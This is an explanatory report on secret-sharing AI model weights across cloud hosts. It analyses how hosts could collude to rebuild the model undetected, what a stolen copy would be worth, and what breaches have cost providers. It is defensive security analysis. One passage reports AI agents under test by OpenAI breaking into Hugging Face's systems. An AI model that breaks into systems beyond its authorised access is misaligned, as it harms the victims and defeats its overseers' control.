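# Game-theoretic analysis of collusion among hosts that hold shares of an AI model's weights

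## How model weights are split between hosts and what counts as collusion

An AI developer that rents computers from another company normally has to put its model on that company's machines, where the company could copy it. With secret sharing, a technique from cryptography, the developer instead splits the model into pieces called shares and gives one to each of several hosting companies, or hosts. A single share is useless on its own, but the hosts can compute the model's answers together by exchanging messages. However, if enough hosts pool their shares, they can rebuild the whole model, and no cryptography prevents this. Whether they would want to depends on profit, risk and trust between companies. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is used to study such questions. No frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is known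 to have run on shares, so most of the relevant evidence comes from related fields, such as the sharing of cryptographic keys and the outsourcing of computation to clouds.

### What a host could copy

The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that a computer combines with a user's input, layer after layer, to produce an answer. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Ordinary inference (running a trained model on new input) needs direct access to all of them. During inference, the weights sit unencrypted in the machine's memory and on the links between its chips, and whoever controls the machine can read them, as Asad and Grunseid point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

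A developer has a commercial reason to object if colluding hosts obtain a full copy of the weights, because they would get the trained model without paying the high cost of training it. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on protecting models, treats the weights as intellectual property for this reason. The developer also has a security reason if the model has dangerous capabilities. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommendations from the research organisation RAND that such models should have defences strong enough to stop state-sponsored thieves.

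### Splitting the number 17

Suppose one weight is the number 17 and all arithmetic is modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of every result. To split the weight between two hosts, the developer picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and gives it to the first host. The second host gets 55, because 62 + 55 = 117, which leaves 17.

The first host now knows only its own share, 62. If the other share is 55, the weight is 17, but if the other share is 18, the weight is 80. Each possible weight from 0 to 99 corresponds to exactly one value of the other share, so every weight is as likely as it was before the host received its share, and more computing power would not help. The two hosts can recover the weight by adding their shares modulo 100. A developer would repeat this for every weight with fresh random numbers and a far larger modulus, typically 2 to the power 64.

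*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a system from the Chinese company Ant Group, uses replicated secret sharing to split a number among three hosts so that any two can recover it. To share the number 17, the developer chooses three random pieces whose sum ends in 17, such as 25 + 40 + 52 = 117, and gives each host a different pair of them.

| Host | Pieces it holds | Piece it lacks |
|---|---|---|
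| A | 25 and 40 | 52 |
| B | 40 and 52 | 25 |
| C | 52 and 25 | 40 |

Host A can add its two pieces to get 65, but the piece it lacks could be anything from 0 to 99, so the weight could be too. If A pools its pieces with B or C, the pair has all three pieces and can compute the weight. A host's two pieces together count as one share.

Cryptographers call this 2-of-3 sharing. In general, k-of-n sharing means that n hosts hold shares and any k of them can rebuild the secret, while any k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. The two-host split above is 2-of-2. With more hosts, the usual method, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the secret in a curve. With k = 2 the curve is a straight line whose starting height is the secret, 17, and each host receives the height of the line at a different point. Any two hosts can work out the line from their points, but one host can't, because many lines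 pass through a single point. A higher k requires a curve with more bends. More than three hosts can take part, and *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties.

With true secret sharing, a host below the threshold has no weights at all. Some systems that look similar give much weaker protection. In *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024) split a model by layers, keeping the first and last layers with the model's owner and sending the middle ones to outside servers. The owner doesn't tell a server which layers it has, but the server can still read them unencrypted. In their two-way split of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, each server held about 3.3 billion of them.

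### How hosts compute on shares

Splitting the stored weights protects them only if the intermediate results are hidden too. Jain and colleagues show this with a naive protocol in which one party keeps part of each weight matrix and an untrusted party holds the rest. If the untrusted party sees both the inputs and outputs of a layer, it can solve for the missing weights. For example, if the layer has a single weight, a party that sees 2 go in and 34 come out knows that the weight is 17.

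Secure multi-party computation is a family of protocols by which several parties compute a result on data split into shares, without any of them seeing the data. In the system of Dong and colleagues, the model's owner distributes shares of the weights to three hosts, and the user does the same with the prompt. The hosts start every layer with shares of its input and end with shares of its output. Only the user combines the final shares into the answer.

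Addition is easy. To add two shared numbers, each host adds the pieces it already has, and no messages pass. Multiplication is harder, and the way the fast protocols handle it explains why two hosts are enough to break them. Suppose the hosts want to multiply a weight x by an input y, each a sum of three pieces:

x · y = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) · (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Multiplying this out gives nine small products, such as x₁y₁ and x₁y₂. A host can compute x₁y₂ on its own only if it holds both piece 1 and piece 2. Because every host holds two of the three pieces, at least one host can compute each product, and each host adds up three of them. It then masks its subtotal with a random number (the three masks cancel out) and sends the result to one neighbour. After this one short message per host, the multiplication is complete and every host again holds two pieces out of three. The overlap between hosts'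 pieces makes this speed possible, but it also means that any two hosts hold all three pieces, so two colluding hosts are enough to recover the shared values.

The developer could make every host necessary by giving each only one piece. Then no host can compute x₁y₂ alone, and the parties need outside help. *SecureRouter* (2026), a two-party system, uses random triples made in advance. Each triple consists of numbers a, b and c with c = a · b, split into shares between the parties, who use them to mask x and y before multiplying. The parties can produce the triples themselves with slower cryptography, or they can rely on a dealer, who then becomes one more party that must not collude.

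Steps that aren't plain multiplication require the most communication between hosts. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions. These functions require comparisons that the hosts can make only through many rounds of messages. Dong and colleagues approximate one such function, GELU, as zero for inputs below −4, the input itself for inputs above 3, and two short polynomials in between.

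### The distance to frontier scale

In 2023 PUMA needed about five minutes to generate one token (a word or part of a word) with a model of 7 billion parameters, and its developers believed that nobody had run so large a model under secure computation before. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveyed 62 systems and found that the record for conventional cryptographic protection has stood at only 13 billion parameters since 2024. Public models had passed a trillion parameters by 2025. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of security in hosted AI, reports that most cryptographic tests use models no larger than BERT, a small language model from 2018.

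Das and colleagues also projected what one token would cost on larger models if today's methods ran unchanged.

| Method | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties with a dealer, preparation not counted | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| Three-party secret sharing | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, partly on encrypted data | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
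| Computing on encrypted data only, one query | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

An unprotected model of 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token. The rows can't be ranked fairly, because each reflects the conditions of its own source, and Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of systems. The first row looks fast partly because it leaves out preparation, which at 70 billion weights would require the dealer to send about 1.4 terabytes of one-time keys for a single query. The three-party row is the closest to the case of several hosts. It is based on PUMA's own measurements, using the time for a second token instead of the slower first one, and it assumes a fast local network that rival companies in separate buildings may not have. Its projected times grow almost in proportion to model size. Extending them to a trillion weights,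 which is further than the survey goes, gives more than six hours per token.

Newer systems are narrowing this speed gap, which Das and colleagues put at three to five orders of magnitude. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up a leading two-server design by a factor of 1.24 to 1.5. By default, it also treats the weights as public and hides only the user's prompt, so some of the work in this field does not aim to protect the weights.

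Developers who want to hide weights from a host have turned to trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a chip. Software inside it can read the data, but the machine's operator can't. The chip also signs a statement of which software it has loaded, which the developer can check before releasing the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic base their whole design on this, and say that computing on encrypted data is not yet mature enough for AI inference. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell versions of this protection. Asad and Grunseid measured a 1–3% loss in throughput on Nvidia's B200 chips when the software was set up well, and 30–40% when it wasn't. They did not test whether the protection can be broken. They also work for a vendor of the technology, but Zhou and colleagues report a similar figure for the previous chip generation, under 7% for most queries.

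For a developer choosing today, secret sharing costs far more than the hardware route, but it lets the developer place trust in something different. The hardware route puts a complete model inside one host's building and depends on the chip withstanding attack by the company that owns it. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly found ways to make such chips leak. With secret sharing, no host has a complete model to extract, and the protection depends on how the hosts behave towards one another.

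### What counts as collusion

Collusion here means that k or more hosts pool their shares, or sell them to one buyer, without the developer's consent. In 2-of-3 sharing, two hosts are enough.

A failure at a single host is not collusion. A thief who breaks into one host, or an employee who walks out with its share, gets only random-looking numbers. A leak still reduces the safety margin, because once host A's share is on the open internet, B or C can rebuild the model alone. Two separate break-ins by the same thief also expose the weights, though neither host agreed to anything. Losing the weights harms the developer either way, but the remedies differ because better security helps against thieves, while a contract or penalty has to influence a host's own decision.

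A host might also send wrong numbers during the computation, which spoils the model's answers. A developer can check for this. Shrestha and colleagues, for instance, gave each part of their model to three servers and compared the results.

Cryptographers distinguish semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the data they handle, from malicious parties, which may deviate from the protocol. Of the 62 systems in the survey by Das and colleagues, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only 4 assume malicious ones. In either case, the security guarantee holds only up to a stated number of dishonest parties. Dong and colleagues prove security when at most one of their three hosts is dishonest, and Ma and colleagues when at most one of two servers is. The premise that fewer than k hosts ever pool their shares is called the non-collusion assumption. The proofs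 assume this without justifying it, which is proper in cryptography, but a developer still has the hard task of finding reasons to believe it.

Defences against cheating in the computation don't prevent collusion, because colluding hosts need not cheat in it. Two hosts can send each other exactly the messages that the protocol prescribes while copying their stored shares to each other by another route. The answers stay correct and the protocol's records don't change. This is passive pooling, and the developer could learn of it only from outside evidence, such as an insider who talks or a rival service that behaves suspiciously like the original. The exposure probability p, which is the chance that someone discovers a collusion and traces it to the hosts responsible, may therefore be small.

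### Payoffs, equilibria and the running example

In game theory, a payoff is what an outcome is worth to a party, measured here in dollars. When the outcome is uncertain, analysts usually weight each possible payoff by its probability, so a 10% chance of losing $50 counts as a $5 loss. A party is self-interested if it chooses whatever gives it the highest payoff calculated this way.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. This standard test is too weak for collusion, which involves several parties changing their choices together. Suppose three hosts all refuse to pool their shares. If only one becomes willing, it still has a single share and cannot rebuild the model, so it gains nothing. Universal refusal is therefore a Nash equilibrium however valuable the model is, and by this test every split with k of 2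 or more would count as safe.

The test has to account for hosts that change their decisions together as a coalition, whose members can pay one another. It should check whether some coalition of k hosts could make all its members better off by pooling their shares, after any payments among themselves.

A host that colludes gains now but risks losing later income, so its decision also depends on how much it values future income. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. With δ = 0.9 per year, a dollar due next year is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar due in two years is worth 81 cents. A host with a low δ gives little weight to future income, either because it is impatient or because it doubts that the business will last.

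One example with simple figures will serve to test the different theories. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | hosts, each with one share | 3 |
| k | hosts needed to rebuild the model | 2 |
| G | gain to each host that colludes | $3 billion |
| M | yearly profit of each host from honest hosting | $1 billion |
| δ | yearly discount factor | 0.9 |
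| L | loss to a host exposed as a thief, besides its future hosting profit | $20 billion |
| p | exposure probability | open |

If two hosts collude, each of them gains G and the third gains nothing. As long as nobody finds out, the two also keep earning M every year, since the developer has no reason to end their contracts. If the collusion is discovered, each colluder loses its future hosting profit plus L, which covers damages, fines and customers who leave its other businesses. G is the same for both colluders only for simplicity, and how much a stolen copy would earn is debatable. The table gives no value for the probability of exposure because no frontier model is known to run on shares, so there is no data on how often hosts pool them or how often they get caught.

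## What a copied frontier model would be worth to the hosts

In the running example, each of the two colluding hosts gains G = $3 billion. Stolen weights have no open market, so a developer would have to estimate G indirectly. It could start from the cost of training a replacement, the time a copy saves, the profit from using the copy in secret, or the price a state or competitor might pay.

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which in November 2026 became the first frontier developer to list its shares. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put its value on the first day at about $2 trillion. That figure is a poor guide to the value of stolen weights because shareholders also own a claim on future models, a customer base and the right to sell openly, while colluding hosts get one version of one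 model.

### The cost of training a replacement

A copy gives the hosts a trained model without the cost of training it. According to RAND (2024), anyone who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) to use it, and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Cloud companies own the computers, and hosts that compute on shares would normally know the architecture already, because they need it to run the protocol.

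RAND quoted training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Spending has grown greatly since then. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, or 57% of its revenue, according to unaudited figures reported by 吕 (2026) in *Anthropic更新招股书*. That total covers every Claude model and includes serving customers as well as training, so it is only a loose ceiling on the computing cost of replacing one model.

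Replacement cost is a poor guide to G for a host that would never have trained a frontier model, because the copy saves it no training costs. Even a host that does train models wouldn't pay the full cost of reproducing one if it could download an equally good model a few months later.

### The time saved over a rival

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, limit how long a stolen copy stays valuable. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A host that steals the best closed model therefore gets it about four months before it could download a comparable model for free.

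Open models' lag behind the frontier varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for a test of spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models* argues that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, though it warns that its data are imperfect.

A lead over other closed models is shorter. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay was about seven weeks. Hosts that copied a leading model would probably do so partway through its time at the top.

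Anthropic's profits give a rough way to convert this time into money. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $0.85 billion of profit a month, so four months would be worth $3.4 billion and seven weeks $1.4 billion. These figures are shaky because the adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and $2 billion of charges for charitable donations. With those included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The quarterly accounts are also unaudited, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

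The method also assumes that the hosts could use the copy immediately and earn as much from it as Anthropic earns from its whole business. On the other hand, Anthropic's profit is what remains after it pays to train its next models, which the hosts would not have to do.

### The profit from covert use

A host could let its own programmers use the copy, or run it behind a product with a different name. Its profit would be the revenue from sales plus the fees it avoids, minus the cost of running the model. Since it has no training costs to recover, it could earn a higher margin than Anthropic on each sale. But it would have to keep sales low, because a popular service that behaves like the original would attract suspicion.

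Cloud companies also earn money from these models legitimately. Amazon (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 among the models available through Bedrock, its AI service. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's sales went through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of every dollar, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If a host used a stolen copy to serve a customer who would otherwise have bought Claude through it, the host would gain at most the other 84 cents, and it would have to pay for the computing itself.

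The running example is generous by this standard. Its G of $3 billion assumes that a copy would earn the pair $1.25 billion in the first month. That is 22% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter and about one and a half times its adjusted monthly profit. Two companies that had to hide what they were selling would struggle to earn that much. Prices are also falling. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

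### The price a buyer might pay

The hosts could instead sell the copy to a state or a competing developer. They would be paid at once, and the buyer would bear the risk that the model soon falls behind. For each host to gain $3 billion, the buyer would have to pay $6 billion. That is about a third of Anthropic's computing bill for nine months, so a state or a large developer could afford it.

Whether anyone would pay that much depends on the alternatives. A buyer can train its own model, wait for an open-weight one, or use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), but it may still be cheaper and safer for a buyer than dealing with thieves.

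The buyer also can't be sure of getting the only copy. The hosts could keep one or sell another, and if the weights reached the open internet, the buyer's copy would give it no advantage over anyone else. A commercial buyer would therefore offer less than it would for an exclusive licence.

### A gain that fades

Whether the hosts use the copy or sell it to a commercial buyer, its value shrinks as better models appear. A standard formula for shrinking income gives the total. Let v be the value of the copy in the first month, g the share of its value that it keeps from one month to the next, and d the monthly discount factor. The second month is then worth v · dg today, the third v · (dg)², and so on:

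total = v + v · dg + v · (dg)² + … = v / (1 − dg)

Everything after the first month is the same series multiplied by dg, so the total equals v plus dg times the total. Solving for the total gives the short form on the right.

In the running example, v = $1.25 billion for the pair, d = 0.99 and g = 0.8. The monthly discount factor d compounds to about 0.89 over a year, close to the yearly 0.9 used elsewhere. Since dg = 0.792, the total is 1.25 / 0.208, or about $6 billion. An equal split gives G = $3 billion each, though how colluders would divide the money in practice is a separate problem. About 60% of the total comes in the first four months and 94% in the first year.

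The result depends heavily on g, as the table shows for the same v and d.

| Share of value kept each month (g) | Time until the copy loses half its value | Total for the pair | G for each host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 month | $2.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 0.65 | 7 weeks | $3.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 0.8 | 3.1 months | $6.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 0.9 | 6.6 months | $11.5 billion | $5.7 billion |
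| 0.95 | 13.5 months | $21.0 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 1 | never | $125 billion | $62.5 billion |

Nobody has measured g for a stolen model, but Epoch's figures suggest a range. If a copy lost half its value in seven weeks, the median time a model stays at the top, g would be 0.65. If losing half its value took as long as open-weight models take to catch up in cyber capabilities, g would be about 0.9. With the same first-month value, G could plausibly be between about $2 billion and $6 billion.

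A steady decline is a simplification. The copy might keep its full value for four months and lose all of it when a free model catches up. The pair would then earn $4.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion each, close to the running example. With a steady decline, the total would fall from $6 billion to $3.8 billion if the hosts needed two months to set up a use for the copy that nobody would notice.

The last row of the table, which looks implausible for one stolen model, describes repeated collusion. If the developer keeps giving shares of each new release to the same hosts, and they pool them every time, their copy stays current. Each theft brings a new risk of exposure, so the hosts couldn't count on $125 billion. But a developer that estimates G from a single release may be leaving out most of the hosts' incentive to collude.

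### What lowers the gain for a cloud company

Unlike ordinary thieves, the large cloud companies own parts of the developers and sell them computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates of the stakes in Anthropic shortly before the company listed. Google and Microsoft bought more shares at the listing, according to The Korea Times. Microsoft also owned 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*.

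| Company | Stake in a frontier developer | Anthropic's minimum spending on its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 9% of Anthropic, plus loan notes that could convert into another 11% | $110 billion |
| Google | At least 6.6% of Anthropic | About $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft | 27% of OpenAI in late 2025, and some Anthropic shares | $44.9 billion |

Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but either company can waive its own limit.

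A stake makes theft less attractive, because the host bears part of the harm to the developer. The direct effect is small. If the copy took $6 billion of profit away from Anthropic, an owner of 9% would bear $0.54 billion of that, and its gain would fall from $3 billion to about $2.5 billion. The effect on the share price could be much larger. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 9% of Anthropic is worth about $180 billion, so a fall of only 1.7% would cancel the whole gain. Investors might react that strongly if Anthropic lost customers for no visible reason. They might not react at all to a copy that a host used only inside its own offices. (A fall in the share price after exposure counts towards L, the loss to an exposed host, and not towards G.)

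The spending commitments affect G less than their size suggests. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, so a host could take some of Anthropic's customers without losing this income, as long as Anthropic stayed solvent and didn't find out. The commitments matter more to what a host would lose if Anthropic ended the relationship.

A host that already has a comparable model gains only the difference in value between the two. In Epoch's table from the spring of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, a gap well within the margin of error. Google would have had little use then for a copy of Claude as a product. A host without a model of that quality would gain more, so the hosts in a real arrangement are unlikely to have the same G.

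### What raises the gain

A company that trains its own models might want a copy to learn from. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that the techniques behind an AI system can bring large commercial and strategic advantages. The weights would reveal only some of these techniques, because most of the knowledge is in code, documents and the staff's heads. But a host with the full model on its own machines could study how it works inside and generate outputs for distillation without the developer's limits. What it learned could remain useful in its own later models after the copy was out of date. So a host like Google might gain a good deal from using the copy for research, even though it gains little from using it as a product.

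A state might pay more than any company because it doesn't need to make a profit. RAND notes that whoever holds the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, which matters to a buyer that wants it for cyberattacks or weapons research. Such a buyer wouldn't mind if another company released a slightly better chatbot seven weeks later, so the copy would lose value more slowly, perhaps at the rate at which open-weight models catch up in cyber capabilities. With g = 0.9 and the same first-month value, the pair could ask for up to $11.5 billion. A state that needed the model urgently might also put the first month's value higher. A developer whose model has dangerous capabilities should therefore check whether its hosts would stay honest at a G well above $3 billion, even if a copy's commercial value is lower.

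## What security failures have cost cloud providers

In the running example, a host exposed as a thief loses L = $20 billion on top of its future hosting profit. No large cloud company is publicly known to have stolen a customer's model, so nobody has observed such a loss directly. The nearest evidence comes from companies that outsiders breached. Economists have measured how far these companies' share prices fell, and several breaches at cloud providers show who paid for the damage.

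### How an event study works

A share price moves every day for many reasons. An event study tries to isolate the effect of one piece of news by comparing how the price moved with how it would probably have moved without that news.

The researcher first estimates how the company's stock usually moves with the market. In the simplest version, the stock's expected daily return is α + β × (market return), where α is its usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. A stock with β = 1.2 tends to fall by 1.2% when the market falls by 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over a few days around the news, and multiplying it by the company's market value converts it to dollars.

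Suppose a cloud company worth $200 billion announces a breach, and its share has α = 0 and β = 1.2.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | −0.5% | −0.6% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Day of the news | −1.0% | −1.2% | −2.0% | −0.8% |
| After the news | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.2% |
| Sum | −1.0% | −1.2% | −1.9% | −0.7% |

The share price fell by 1.9%, of which 1.2 points were due to the market. The breach accounts for the other 0.7 points, or $1.4 billion. One company's result could easily be chance, so researchers average the results of many incidents and test whether the average differs from zero by more than chance would produce.

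Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, measured how share prices responded to 776 reports of attacks on US companies between 2012 and 2022. They estimated each share's normal returns over 250 trading days, ending 50 days before the news, and corrected for differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares. The average abnormal return was −0.15% on the day of the news and −0.30% over three days. Over eleven days, the average was no longer statistically different from zero.

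The estimated three-day loss of $619 million per incident comes from multiplying 0.30% by the companies' average market value of $206 billion. This step is weaker than the rest of the method because a few giant companies pull up the average, and their shares may not have fallen by the same percentage as those of smaller companies.

### How far share prices fall

Early studies disagreed about whether share prices fell after companies announced breaches. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) examined 66 breaches from the first years of the commercial internet. The breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value, or $1.65 billion each, within two days, while the shares of companies that sold security products rose. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar,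 2007) found no significant fall, even after separating the incidents by type of breach and company.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that researchers often had the wrong date for the news. Kamiya, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, checked the dates by hand. They identified 307 attacks on 224 US companies between 2005 and 2017 in which outsiders took personal information, and could measure the share-price reaction to 165 of them. Share prices fell by an average of 0.84% over three days. The average fall was 1.09% when the attackers took financial data such as card numbers, and a statistically insignificant 0.23% when they didn't.

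Their most useful result for estimating L compares the fall in victims' share values with the direct costs of the attacks. For 21 attacks with known costs, share values fell by $24.2 billion in total. Investigations, repairs and legal penalties came to about 5% of that, and fines from regulators to only $2 million. The comparison includes only attacks followed by a fall in the share price, so it exaggerates the gap. Still, investors seem to have expected losses well beyond the direct costs. In the article as published, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) report that the loss beyond direct costs was larger for companies whose sales growth suffered more. When attackers took financial data, the victims' yearly sales growth fell by 3.2 percentage points relative to similar companies, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

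Competitors' shares also fell, by 0.37% over three days. If investors reacted the same way to the exposure of collusion, the honest third host in the running example would be hurt too.

*Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, questions how certain the earlier findings are. Companies that suffer attacks often resemble one another, so their shares tend to move together, and news of an attack makes prices more volatile. A test that ignores the shared movement treats the incidents as more independent than they are. In the paper's data for 2012–2022, shares fell by an average of 0.89%, close to earlier results, but the fall was no longer statistically significant after correcting for both problems. Data breaches were an exception, with an average loss of 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. The median loss for US-listed companies across all types of incident was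 $123 million, so a few very large losses dominate the averages. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

More recent studies report larger falls, but they cover more serious incidents. Since late 2023, US companies have had to report cyber incidents to the stock-market regulator if they judge them to be material, meaning important to investors. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) examined 54 of these filings and found an average return of −3.07% over seven trading days. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (Clare and Coggeshall, 2026) followed companies for longer after 176 incidents that each affected at least 10,000 people. After 251 trading days, about a year, their shares had done 4.86% worse than the average US company in the index.

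Many other things can affect a share price over a year. Clare and Coggeshall didn't test whether the gap could be due to chance, and more than half of their incidents were in finance and health care, which may have had a poor year for unrelated reasons. They also work for a group that sells cyber-risk scores.

The worst cases cost companies far more than any of these averages. Insurance Business' *Cyber events tied to shareholder losses* describes a study by the insurance broker Aon in which 56 of 1,414 cyber events led to heavy media coverage and a measurable fall in the share price. Those 56 companies lost 27% of their value on average. Aon picked them partly because their shares fell, so the figure doesn't measure the loss from a typical breach. But a cloud company caught stealing a frontier model would certainly draw heavy coverage, so its loss might be among the worst 4%.

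### What happened to cloud providers

The companies in these studies mostly lost data about their own customers. But the data on a cloud provider's machines belong to other companies, and those companies may bear the cost of a breach.

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China forged access to Microsoft's cloud email service using one of the company's signing keys, which its systems relied on to recognise genuine logins. Microsoft couldn't establish how the group had got the key. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to study major incidents, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

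The Board had no power to fine anyone, and no regulator is known to have fined Microsoft over the intrusion. Microsoft did start giving customers security logs it had previously charged for. Its share price rose on the day after it disclosed the attack and reached a record a week later, when it announced prices for its AI products. The share price hardly moved when the Board published its criticism the following April. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 23% in the financial year that began in the month of the disclosure, so any customers who left made little difference to revenue.

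The 2019 breach of Capital One, an American bank that kept its data on Amazon's cloud, cost the customer much more than the provider. A former Amazon employee got in through a firewall that the bank had configured wrongly, and copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. The day after Capital One disclosed the breach, its shares fell by 5.9%, which took roughly $2.7 billion off its value, while Amazon's shares fell by less than 1%. Capital One paid an $80 million fine to a banking regulator and funded the $190 million settlement of a class action that had also named Amazon as a defendant. In 2020 the bank closed its last data centre and moved entirely to the cloud, with Amazon as its main provider.

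In 2024 thieves took data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. They logged in with passwords that malware had stolen from customers' employees and contractors. The affected accounts didn't require a second proof of identity, a protection that Snowflake had left customers to switch on. Snowflake and the security company Mandiant warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected. One victim, the phone company AT&T, lost call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. It later agreed to pay $177 million to settle claims over two breaches, including $28 million for the Snowflake theft.

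Snowflake itself faced lawsuits that summer, and its share price fell. Investors were also worried about its growth, so the breach's part in the fall is unclear. The shares rose by about a third in one day in November 2024 after good results, which left them above their level before the thefts became public. Existing customers spent 26% more than a year earlier, according to Snowflake's results for the year to January 2025. Some customers may have left, but that average increase rules out a mass departure.

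In March 2025 a hacker offered for sale what he described as 6 million records from Oracle's cloud login systems. Oracle denied any breach of Oracle Cloud. It later told customers that an intruder had taken usernames from two obsolete servers, that these servers were not part of its current cloud, and that the passwords on them were unusable. Customers sued, but no fine or large loss of business is publicly known. The incident's effect on Oracle's share price is hard to isolate because new US tariffs shook the whole market within weeks. In September the shares rose by 36% in one day after Oracle announced very large new cloud contracts, mostly for AI.

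None of these four providers is known to have lost close to $20 billion from its breach. In the Capital One and Snowflake cases, customers paid most of the identifiable costs, partly because their own settings had let the attackers in. A provider that stole a model itself could not shift the blame to its customer's settings.

More recently, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In early September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, so the breach didn't make it worthless. It is impossible to tell whether the breach lowered the price, because Hugging Face had no public share price to compare before and after. Nvidia may also have wanted Hugging Face's community of developers more than its hosting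 business. Most of the models on Hugging Face are free to download, so its customers had less reason to leave than a developer with secret weights would have.

### Why theft could cost more than a breach

These cases all involve negligence at most. A customer can forgive a negligent host that repairs its systems, but better software does not protect against a host that chose to steal. Other customers would have to ask whether that host had copied their data too.

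Research on accounting fraud suggests that investors punish deliberate dishonesty heavily. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 US companies that faced enforcement action for misstating their accounts. It estimated that the damage to their reputations, through lower sales and more expensive financing, was over 7.5 times as large as all legal penalties combined. The comparison with a cloud host is imperfect because accounting fraud deceives the investors who set the share price, while theft from a customer would deceive the people who buy the host's services. The damage to a host might therefore appear more in sales than in the cost of borrowing.

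Stealing a trade secret is also a federal crime in the US. A convicted company can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. The individuals responsible face up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if they meant to benefit a foreign government. The owner can also sue for its losses and the thief's gains, and a court can triple the award if the theft was wilful and malicious.

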